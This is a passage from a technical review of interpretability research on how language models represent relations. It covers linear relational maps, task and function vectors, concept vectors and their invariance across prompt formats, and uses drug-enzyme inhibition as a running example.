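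The number of possible answers has a separate effect on faithfulness. Maps for the gender of a first name and the continent of a landmark were more faithful than the lens predicted. A map with only two possible answers can do well even though no name is "known for" its gender. Maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs were less faithful than predicted, because there are hundreds of possible answers and almost every subject has its own.

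In the relation between a person and their university, the universities vary, but the model's first token is "University" for 54 of the 91 people. A map that always gave "University" would agree with the model 59% of the time, which is also the faithfulness that Rohweder and colleagues report for this relation.

### What a correlation of 0.74 leaves open

Squaring the correlation of 0.7355 gives 0.54, so differences in lens rank account for a little over half of the variation in the ranking of the maps. The relation could still explain much of the rest. The correlation is also less reliable than its four decimal places suggest. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects on which they then scored it, which inflates the maps' scores. Two of the relations, about the years in which presidents were born and elected, also needed a correction. The tokenizer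 split off the space before each year, so the map and the model were counted as agreeing perfectly because both predicted a space. Correcting this was clearly right, but without the correction the correlation would have been 0.416.

Results for other models vary. The logit lens, in the last column, is another readout that does not use the relation.

| Model | Correlation of faithfulness with entity lens | With logit lens |
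|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The association is positive in all seven models, but it is weakest in GPT-J, the model researchers have used for much of the work on these maps. It also depends on the prompt. In Qwen3 8B, adding a line break at the start of the original prompt raised it from 0.34 to 0.66.

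All these figures compare whole relations. Within a relation, the median correlation between a fact ranking high in the lens and the map getting it right was only 0.235, and for universities it was −0.401. Rohweder and colleagues attribute some of this to names that lead the model to the wrong entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top five include "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit a Brazilian rabbi called Henry Sobel. The lens may therefore predict which relations have good maps without showing whether a particular answer came from the subject's state.

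The lens gives one ranking for France, but the model gives different answers when asked for the capital and for the currency. Even if both answers are prominent in the subject's state, the choice between them has to depend on the relation.

### Exchanging the parts of two maps

Rohweder and colleagues looked for this selection inside the map itself. In their version of the formula, β also scales the Jacobian inside the constant:

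βWs + b_β, where b_β = average of f(sᵢ) − βJᵢsᵢ.

Here f(sᵢ) is the model's final state for reference subject i. Only the term βWs depends on the subject s, so one experiment combined the constant from the map for capitals with the subject term from the map for largest cities. It used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia. A second experiment made the same exchange for 24 athletes, using the relations for their sport and their playing position. The table counts correct answers.

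| Constant taken from | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Entity lens as subject term | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

This version of the lens averages Jᵢs without subtracting the reference subjects. When the subject term came from the relation for largest cities and the constant came from the relation for capitals, the map still produced 12 capitals. The constant alone produced none, so the correct answers required both parts.

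This suggests a compromise between the two readings. The matrix picks out things associated with the subject, such as a country's prominent cities, and could often be swapped for the matrix of a related relation. The constant then shifts the output towards the specific answer. If that is right, the matrix can be a property extractor, as Christ and colleagues describe, while the formula as a whole is still specific to the relation.

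The experiment is small, and the maps for the two city relations were each right for only 12 of 22 countries to begin with. Rohweder and colleagues also chose β = 3 after looking at an earlier version of the analysis that used many of the same subjects. They considered the mother and father relations the strongest test because both have the same kind of answer, but the maps for them almost never work.

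### How the answer gets into the subject's state

The association could plausibly come from text that often mentions the two things together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and objects of factual relations occur together in the training data of two OLMo models and GPT-J. They compared these counts with how often edits through the map changed the model's answer. In the OLMo models the correlation was 0.82, higher than for the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone.

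Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues could check earlier stages of training for the OLMo models, and how early a model reached its threshold made little difference. Below the threshold, a model may complete facts correctly without having a good map for them. For example, stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time.

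Merullo and colleagues use co-occurrence counts as a proxy for how often text states the relation, but the counts don't record which relation a sentence states. A sentence saying that clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 and one saying that rifampicin induces it each add one to the count for their pair. So if both pairs co-occur often, the model could link both drugs strongly to the enzyme, and the maps could work well, without the model distinguishing inhibition from induction.

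Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe a way of storing facts that would keep them apart. In their mathematical construction, the vector for a subject is a row of blocks, one for each relation:

s = (v₁, v₂, …, v_R),

where v_r encodes the subject's answer for relation r. To answer a question, the multi-layer perceptron keeps the block for the relation in the question and discards the others. For any one relation, this selection is a matrix with ones along the diagonal of one block and zeros everywhere else. That matrix extracts something the subject's vector already holds, and it is also specific to the relation, so neither reading would be wrong about it.

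When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small one-layer transformers on random facts, each subject vector was approximately the sum of one attribute vector per relation. They then froze the perceptron and gave the subjects new vectors built from new facts. The perceptron answered correctly without retraining, so it was selecting answers from the subject vectors rather than storing them.

These are toy models, and the tests on full language models are preliminary. For a real model, the important question is how fine the blocks are. Christ and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-J may have something like one block for "associated country" where a person would distinguish birthplace, location and cuisine. A model could likewise have one block for "associated enzyme", or separate blocks for the enzymes a drug inhibits and those it induces.

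### Answers for subjects that do not exist

A map can produce an answer for any vector, including one that contains no relevant fact. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, tested whether models similarly answer questions about subjects they know nothing about. They invented subjects for 15 relations and put 200 questions per relation to four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models should have declined to answer, but one gave "United States" as the country of the nonexistent "Tedoso Hall".

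The models invented answers more often for relations that are more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues measured linearity on real subjects, by how much closer a fitted map brings the subject's vector to the direction of the object's vector. When the models answered questions about real subjects incorrectly, their answers were also more often of the right type if the relation was linear. For example, they might name a real company that did not make the product in question.

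One interpretation is that a linear relation makes it easy for the model to produce the right kind of word, such as a country, even when the subject's state contains nothing to determine which country. That would be consistent with the map's constant term carrying the relation. But Lu and colleagues did not intervene in the models or apply the fitted maps to the invented subjects, and plausible answers are also easier to guess for some relations than for others. In medicine, the worry is that a model might name CYP3A4 for an unfamiliar drug because it is a plausible enzyme.

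### Different models and different wordings

Whether a relation is linear also depends on the model and on how the question is asked. Valer and colleagues applied their probe at every layer to the hidden state for a sentence without the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe could read a sentence's language and tense from early layers, while truthfulness and the distinction between fact and opinion became clearest in the middle layers.

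They also reworded the question about truthfulness so that the answers were "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", or "Yes" and "No". This made little difference in Llama, as expected if the model reads a stored property each time. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe's success varied considerably with the wording, especially at early layers. Because the sentence's state was the same for every wording, the difference must come from how Gemma's answers depend on the question.

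Valer and colleagues also measured how close a model comes to giving the same answer every time, with 1 meaning complete uniformity. Gemma scored 0.91 on fact versus opinion. A probe can match answers like these by always giving the same output, so we would learn little about the sentence from a good match.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, linearity does not depend on how a particular model arranges its vectors. A model's probability for token y after text x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final hidden state and g(y) is the output layer's vector for the token. If M is an invertible matrix, replacing every f(x) by Mf(x) and every g(y) by (M⁻¹)ᵀg(y) changes the hidden states but not the dot products, so the new model gives every text the same probabilities as the old one.

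Now suppose the old model represents a question q linearly, meaning that f(s followed by q) = Af(s) + a for every s. Writing f′ = Mf for the new model's states, we get

f′(s followed by q) = MAM⁻¹f′(s) + Ma,

which is again a matrix plus a constant. Two models with the same probabilities can also differ in parts of their hidden states that have no effect on the output. The theorem therefore requires the linear structure to lie in the parts that do have an effect. Then either all models with the same probabilities have it or none do.

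Under those conditions, linearity depends on what the model predicts, not on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This does not favour either reading, since the equation holds whether A extracts a property or encodes a relation. The theorem also covers only final hidden states, whereas most maps in this literature start from middle layers. It compares models with identical probabilities. Llama and Gemma have different probabilities, so the theorem is compatible with the differences Valer and colleagues found.

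### Testing "inhibits" against "induces"

Rifampicin is a useful test case because it inhibits RNA polymerase but induces CYP3A4. A map specific to "inhibits" should send rifampicin to RNA polymerase, while a map that extracts the associated enzyme may send it to CYP3A4 for either verb. Clarithromycin can't distinguish between these maps, because CYP3A4 is the right answer for "inhibits" and also a likely answer for "associated enzyme".

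With enough drugs of this kind, a researcher could fit a map for each verb, test each map on the other verbs, and then swap the maps' constants. If the swap changed the answer for rifampicin from RNA polymerase to CYP3A4, the result would match what Rohweder and colleagues found for cities. But the constant comes from prompts in which the researcher has already written "inhibits", so finding the relation there would show that the model responds to the verb in the prompt. It would leave open whether the model would attribute inhibition to the drug without being told.

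To test that, the researcher can make the relation the answer. The subject is still the drug, but the prompt asks for its effect on CYP3A4, and the possible objects are "inhibition", "induction" and "none". A property extractor is enough for this purpose, provided that the property is "inhibits CYP3A4" and not something coarser such as "interacts with other drugs". With only three answers, the map could score well by guessing, so the researcher has to compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. The test drugs should also include some inducers from the same class as a known inhibitor. For example, rifampicin induces CYP3A4 and clarithromycin inhibits it, but both are antibiotics, so a map that had learned only "antibiotic" would get at least one of them wrong.

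## Function vectors and task vectors: an operation as something the model can be told to do

A linear relational embedding replaces a computation that the model would otherwise perform, whereas function vectors and task vectors only select which computation the model performs. Both kinds of vector come from in-context learning prompts, such as the list of opposites "hot: cold, tall: short, early:". Two groups independently published methods for extracting them in October 2023.

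### Replacing one hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two steps. If S stands for the examples and x for the new word, or query, the model first computes a vector θ from the examples alone and then applies it to the query:

θ = A(S),  answer = f(x; θ).

Attention gives every layer access to both the examples and the query, so a transformer doesn't guarantee this separation. Hendel and colleagues therefore enforced it. They ran the model on a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where Plum is a dummy query unrelated to the word they wanted to test, and took the hidden state at the last arrow after some layer L as the task vector θ. They then ran the model on "Corn →", with no examples, and replaced the arrow's hidden state after layer L with θ.

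From that layer on, the arrow's position holds a state that the model computed for Plum. Attention heads at that position can still read the earlier text, which in this run is only "Corn". If the model continues with "Yellow", it has found the colour from "Corn" by applying the task that θ supplied.

Hendel and colleagues chose L for each model on separate data, and an intermediate layer always worked best. They tested 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the task vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt, while with neither examples nor vector they were right only 10 to 20% of the time. The averages conceal some large differences between tasks, as in these results for LLaMA-13B:

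| Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |

In an ordinary run, the model could use the examples directly instead of the state at the arrow. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairings, with tasks on letters and lists, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The vector mostly outweighed the examples in these tests, but three pairs of easy tasks, all with one-token answers, are a narrow basis for a general claim.

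*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector has formed if the model performs almost as well with the vector as with the examples, and better than with neither. By that standard, the past-tense vector above has clearly formed, but it is doubtful that the French one has.

The vector's contents are less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, θ might be closer to a blend of Apple–Red and Lime–Green than to an abstract rule, and the later layers would still have to infer the task from the blend.

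### Adding up the outputs of a few attention heads

A hidden state at the last token contains information besides the task, such as traces of the query. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the task. They first averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average to a prompt without examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. To improve on that, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task from the examples to the last token, using the following procedure for antonyms.

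1. Run the model on N antonym prompts that it completes correctly, each with its own examples and query. For each head j, average its output at the last token:

   ā_j = (1/N) Σ a_j(pᵢ).

   Because the queries differ, information about any one of them tends to average out.

2. Write prompts with the answers shuffled, such as "hot: short, tall: late, early: cold, big:". The format and vocabulary stay the same, but the pairs no longer have a relation in common.

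3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt p̃, replace the output of a single head with ā_j, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer y rises:

   effect of j = P(y | p̃, with a_j set to ā_j) − P(y | p̃).

   If the probability of "small" goes from 0.05 to 0.20, the head's effect on this prompt is 0.15.

4. Average the effect over many shuffled prompts and over all the tasks in the study. This is the head's average indirect effect. Keep the set H of heads that score highest, which is 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.

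5. Add up the antonym averages of those heads:

   v = Σ ā_j, over the heads j in H.

The sum v is the function vector for antonyms. Todd and colleagues added it to the hidden state h at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. A task vector replaces h instead.

Because the fourth step pools the tasks, the vectors for antonyms and capitals come from the same heads and differ only in what those heads output. In GPT-J, the heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, for instance to "cold" and "short" more than to "hot" and "tall". The hidden state at "cold" may well reflect the "hot" before it, but the attention pattern would be the same if the heads mostly encoded what kind of word the answers are.

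### How well function vectors work

Todd and colleagues report average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capitals of countries, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

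On 34 further tasks without examples, the averages were lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. Selecting the heads helped, because adding the averaged hidden state instead gave GPT-J only 9.5% on the original six tasks.

These figures count only the queries that a model answers correctly when the prompt contains ten examples. The 57.5% therefore means that the model answers a little over half of those queries correctly when it is given the vector instead of the examples. Todd and colleagues report similar results when they include the other queries.

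The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the antonym of x appeared within the next five tokens 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it. For "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the vector raised the figure from 2.4% to 52.7%. The vector can thus override an explicit instruction in the prompt, though its success varies a good deal with the format.

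A function vector sometimes does more than its examples showed. The English-to-French examples translate single words, but with the vector made from them, GPT-J sometimes went on to write the rest of the sentence in French.

### Whether this is word arithmetic

A simpler account is that such a vector might act as a constant offset. In older systems that gave each word one fixed vector, the difference between Poland and Warsaw was roughly the same as the difference between China and Beijing, so adding the same vector to any country led roughly to its capital. If function vectors work this way, they are a special case of the map βWs + b in which the matrix leaves s unchanged.

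In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found offsets of this kind in GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers. They asked the model for the capital of Poland and read its hidden states with the logit lens. The top token was "Poland" at layer 18, and at layer 19 the multi-layer perceptron added a vector that changed it to "Warsaw".

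They saved the perceptron outputs from one such prompt and substituted them for the outputs in layers 18 to 23 on nonsense text, such as the words "table mug free China" repeated. The model normally continues this pattern with "China", but after the substitution it ranked "Beijing" first. Over all countries, the capital ranked first 21.3% of the time, and its average rank rose from about tenth to third. Similar vectors made the capitalised form of a word the top prediction 53.5% of the time and the past tense 7.8% of the time. Subtracting the capitalisation vector made words lower-case, as expected of an offset.

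In GPT-J the same method worked well for capitalisation and less well for the other two tasks. Merullo and colleagues also found no evidence of the mechanism for relations that are not one-to-one. "Inhibits" is not one-to-one in either direction, since many drugs inhibit CYP3A4 and clarithromycin inhibits a transporter as well.

Todd and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that function vectors are something else. One is a short proof about antonyms. Suppose an offset v turned every word w into its opposite w′. Since each is the opposite of the other, we would need

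w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w.

Adding these equations gives 2v = 0, so v would be zero and every word would be its own antonym. The function vector for antonyms has an effect, so it can't be an offset.

This rules out a constant offset but not every linear rule. The formula w′ = c − w, with c constant, passes the test, since applying it twice gives c − (c − w) = w. A linear relational embedding whose matrix reverses the relevant directions could therefore handle antonyms. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, argue that models do solve such tasks linearly. They took six models, reduced the hidden states to the 30 directions along which they vary most, and fitted the formula

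answer = α × query + β × separator + γ

along each direction, where the separator is the "A:" before the answer. For antonyms, the best three fits in each model explained between 86% and 97% of the variation on average, compared with 1 or 2% when they shuffled the answers.

These close fits may describe the result of the computation rather than the computation itself. The model predicts the answer at the separator, and the fits are best in later layers, where its state may already contain the prediction. Lee and Vijayan also altered the model's state at the last separator along the three best directions. In three of the four models they tested, this changed the answer in at least 96% of trials, while an equally large change along the three worst directions did so in at most 25%. The best directions therefore affect the answer, but the test doesn't show whether the model adds and subtracts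 along them. It also covered only capitals, sports and companies, not antonyms.

Todd and colleagues' second reason concerns vocabulary. If a function vector only made certain words more likely, a different vector that favoured the same words should work as well. Passing the vectors through the output layer does tend to give words from the right set. The vector for plurals gives "cards" and "stocks", and the one for capitals gives "Moscow" and "Paris". The antonym vector gives "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", which suggest reversal but don't look like a list of likely answers.

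Todd and colleagues then constructed vectors to match the scores of each function vector's top 100 words. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms and from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals. When they matched the scores of all 50,000 or so tokens, accuracy recovered to 39.6% for antonyms but dropped to 29.0% for capitals. The top-100 result is easier to interpret, and it shows that matching the favoured words is not enough to reproduce a function vector's full effect. Matching every token constrains a vector of a few thousand coordinates so tightly that the return of much of the antonym vector's effect is unsurprising.

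The last reason is that function vectors lose nearly all their effect in late layers. Because layers only add to the hidden state, an offset that acts directly on the output should work at any layer. The loss suggests that later components have to process the vector nonlinearly, so adding it after them is too late. The offsets in GPT-2 Medium, by contrast, work best in late layers. Some of the decline could also occur because hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length changes them less. But the drop is sharp, and sharpest in the largest models, which fits the first explanation better.

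### Which heads the model needs

Adding a function vector shows that the output of certain heads can make the model perform a task, but not that the model needs those heads when the prompt contains examples. The main alternative explanation of in-context learning was induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing their output with its average over many tasks. Disabling function vector heads reduced accuracy on new tasks far more than disabling induction heads did. They then repeated the test without the few heads that score highly on both measures. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction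 heads now reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads still reduced it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The two kinds of head are still related, because many function vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that simple copying helps the model learn the more abstract mechanism.

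Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, divide what the model does into two different parts. When a prompt labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", the model has to recognise that the answer is one of these two words (task recognition) and work out which reviews get which (task learning). Yang and colleagues looked for heads that push the hidden state towards the labels in general and for heads that push it from the wrong label towards the right one.

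They disabled the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama3-8B. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, the model still mostly gave valid labels, but its accuracy fell by about 30%, to not much better than guessing.

They then built vectors from each kind of head and added them to prompts with no examples. In classification, vectors from the recognition heads restored the accuracy that the examples had given, while those from the learning heads helped less. Vectors from the learning heads gave better results when the task was writing a positive or negative review, where there is no fixed set of answers.

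Suppose a vector improves a model's answers when the choices are "inhibition", "induction" and "none". The vector may only make the model choose among these three words, while all the information about the particular drug comes from elsewhere. To test whether the vector does more than this, a researcher should check whether the model confuses the three labels less often, as well as whether it uses them.

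Yang and colleagues also found that recognition heads overlap considerably with induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt, however, give induction heads only a small role. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Copying an earlier label is useful in classification, where the right answer has usually appeared in the prompt already, but the antonym of a new word usually hasn't appeared.

### Spatial relations in pictures

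*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, two models that take images and text and have about 4 billion parameters each. The model sees an image of several objects and the name of one of them, and has to name the object in a particular relation to it, such as the one above it. Four earlier images with answers show which relation applies.

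Their control prompts are more demanding than shuffled word pairs. Instead of always giving the object above, the examples give objects above, below, to the left and to the right, with each relation occurring once. This rules out heads that only register "some nearby object", because the answers in the control prompts are nearby objects too. For enzymes, the equivalent control prompt would mix inhibitors with inducers.

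The extracted vectors had modest effects. On images of objects not used in extracting them, Qwen3-VL named the right object 23.3% of the time with the vector and 21.3% with four examples. Each image contains five other objects, so naming one at random would be right 20% of the time. Fu and colleagues then trained the vector on 1,000 images with answers, leaving the model unchanged, and accuracy on the new objects rose to 72.2%. In OpenFlamingo, training raised accuracy only from 11% to 13.6%.

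The 72.2% result for Qwen3-VL shows that the model can apply the relation "above" to unfamiliar objects if it gets the right vector. But that vector came from training optimised for correct answers, and the model may never produce anything like it when it reads examples. The result is therefore not evidence of how the model normally represents "above".

### What the model still has to compute

The methods differ in what turns the subject into the answer.

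| Object | What the researcher takes from the model | How the researcher uses it | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relational embedding | Jacobians and output states for several subjects | applies it to a subject's hidden state | the matrix and the constant |
| Offset in GPT-2 Medium | perceptron outputs from one prompt | substitutes them in late layers | the addition itself |
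| Task vector | one hidden state | replaces the state at the last token | the model's remaining layers |
| Function vector | average outputs of selected heads, summed | adds it to the state at the last token | the model's remaining layers |

Suppose a researcher wants a function vector for "inhibits" and writes prompts such as "simvastatin: HMG-CoA reductase, rifampicin: RNA polymerase, itraconazole:". The examples need different objects, as they do for a map, or the vector could just make "CYP3A4" more likely. The researcher then adds the resulting vector as the model processes the prompt "clarithromycin:", and the model continues with "CYP3A4". The vector is the same for every drug, so the choice of enzyme depends on the word "clarithromycin" and what the model has stored about it.

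A linear relational embedding for "inhibits" could produce the same answer through a computation the model never uses. A function vector avoids that problem because the model itself retrieves the answer. For the same reason, the vector doesn't show how the retrieval works. The model might apply a matrix to the drug's hidden state, as in Hernandez and colleagues' maps, or do something with no simple formula. Unlike W, the vector also can't be inverted to work out an edit to the drug's hidden state, and adding its negative to the prompt would not turn CYP3A4 back into clarithromycin.

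## Whether a function vector stands for the relation or for the way it was asked

Suppose a researcher builds a function vector for "inhibits" from prompts that list drugs, each followed by a colon and an enzyme it inhibits. A pharmacy exam would test the same relation with lettered options, and a French product label would state it in French. If the vector represents only the relation, prompts in these other forms should produce roughly the same vector. If it also represents the format, such as "an English word after a colon", the researcher may fail to detect it when a model answers the exam question, even though the model is using the relation.

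Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, define the property that such a vector should have. Let f(x) be the model's internal representation of a prompt x, and let T be a set of changes that leave the relation alone, such as translating the prompt or adding lettered options. The representation is invariant if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T.

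In practice, two vectors never match exactly, so researchers measure their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles).

### Seven relations in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven relations, which they call concepts: antonyms, synonyms, word to category, cause to effect, translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. For each, they built 50 prompts with examples in English, 50 with examples in another language, and 50 multiple-choice prompts in English, for a total of 1,050. One multiple-choice example for antonyms gives the word "unveil" with the options "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal", and the answer is the letter for "conceal". They ran the prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and on Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

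They chose heads by their effect on the answer, as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged the effect over all three formats. They then summed these heads' outputs for each prompt to get its function vector, and compared the vectors. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by format. Those from the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, although the prompts covered seven relations. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal if one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt.

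Function vectors from multiple-choice prompts formed their own cluster even when the model had to answer with a word, as in the other prompts, instead of a letter. Opiełka and colleagues tested this by listing the options without letters, because the difference in answer format could have explained the separate cluster.

They also kept only the three heads that ranked among the top ten in every format. Within the multiple-choice prompts, these heads' outputs did group by relation, but they remained nearly orthogonal to the outputs for the same relation in open-ended prompts. Function vectors therefore contain information about the relation, but its direction depends on the format, so a researcher can't use the direction for "antonym" learned from one format to recognise antonyms in the other.

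### Choosing heads by what they represent

Activation patching finds attention heads that change the answer. Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to find heads that represent a relation similarly across formats. A small example has two imaginary heads and four prompts, which cover two relations in two formats. For each head, we record how similar its outputs are for each pair of prompts.

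| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cause open-ended, cause multiple-choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Antonym open-ended, cause open-ended | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, cause multiple-choice | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Antonym open-ended, cause multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, cause open-ended | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

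Each column lists the entries below the diagonal of a four-by-four matrix. The entries above the diagonal repeat them, and the diagonal compares each prompt with itself. A head's score is the rank correlation between its column and the column of ones and zeros. Head A's two highest similarities are for the pairs that share a relation, so it scores 0.83, the highest possible here, since ties among the ones and zeros keep it below 1. Head B scores 0. If the ones marked pairs with the same format instead, the two scores would swap.

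With 1,050 prompts there are about 550,000 pairs. Opiełka and colleagues scored every head in this way and added up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads (five in Llama 3.1 70B) to get a concept vector. In all four models, concept vectors carried more information about the relation than function vectors did and less about the type of question. They still depended partly on format, since concept vectors from the same type of question had a mean similarity of 0.55. Some of their advantage also comes from how the heads were chosen, because the researchers selected them for carrying information about the relation on the same prompts used in the comparison.

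The five best heads for concept vectors did not include any of the five best for function vectors in any of the models. Two unrelated selections of five would also almost never overlap, because models of this size have roughly 800 to 5,000 heads. The result shows that a head's large effect on the answer is a poor guide to whether it represents the relation stably, but a head can have both properties. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the two lists share 13 of their top 100 heads, where chance would give about two.

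### From "salty" to "sweet"

Opiełka and colleagues tested the vectors on new prompts that mixed two tasks. Each prompt contained three examples of one relation and two of English-to-French translation, followed by a new word, which the models tended to translate. When a prompt mixing antonyms and translations ended in "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector taken from prompts in one of the three formats. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points.

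| Source of the vector | With a function vector | With a concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French examples | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice prompts | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet, so the function vector from French prompts produced an antonym in the wrong language. The one from multiple-choice prompts produced the bracket that comes before a lettered answer. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as those from French prompts did, so part of what these vectors encode seems to be a general signal for a foreign language.

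The concept vector led to "sweet" each time. In another test, with Spanish antonyms, concept vectors taken from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish answers, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vector apparently strengthened the task, while the prompt determined the language.

Across the other relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, but often lost that advantage when the formats differed. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. The antonym example probably overstates how well both kinds work, since Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose how many heads to include and how strongly to apply the vectors. In their 2025 experiments with the two Llama models, function vectors and concept vectors for antonyms both had almost no effect on open-ended prompts when they were taken from multiple-choice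 ones. The 35-point gain for "sweet" is encouraging, but vectors from multiple-choice prompts do not yet transfer reliably.

### Cause and effect, "next" and "previous"

Cause to effect is the closest of the seven relations to a pharmacological mechanism. The pairs came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and include "stumble: fall" and "storm: flood". Opiełka and colleagues present the steering results for this relation as curves and give token-level numbers only for antonyms, so there is no table for a cause like the one for "salty". Their method may also suit causation less well, because it selects heads that represent each of the seven relations similarly across formats. They acknowledge that it could miss a head that does this only for causation.

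Even a perfect concept vector for cause and effect would not distinguish our two drugs, because it would fit both clarithromycin and rifampicin. A vector for "inhibits" would have to separate two kinds of causation, and the seven relations include only one causal relation. Antonyms and synonyms are closer to such a pair, because they connect the same kinds of words in opposite ways.

The 2025 paper also looked for concept vectors for "next" and "previous". It tested these relations in lists the model knows (Monday to Tuesday) and in puzzles where the answer is the word just before or after a star. No head in either Llama model represented "next" or "previous" similarly across these tasks. The best score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations such as antonyms. Yet Llama 3.1 70B completed the familiar lists with 98% accuracy and solved 62% of the puzzles.

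A model can therefore apply a relation correctly even when this method detects no general representation of it. Opiełka and colleagues think the lack of one limits generalization. On puzzles where "abc" becomes "abd" and the model has to change another string in the same way, Llama 3.1 70B was right 35% of the time with the normal alphabet, 10% with the mildest reordering and 0% with the two strongest. But the model did poorly even with the normal alphabet, and their method detects only linear representations. It's also debatable whether "next" is one relation here. For a model, recalling that Tuesday follows Monday may have little in common with finding a word beside a star, except that English uses "next" for both.

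### Instructions instead of examples

The prompts so far all present the relation through examples, but a doctor is more likely to ask a question or give an instruction. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They had a larger model write the instructions. They largely followed the original method, but replaced the shuffled examples with uninformative texts of similar length and probability.

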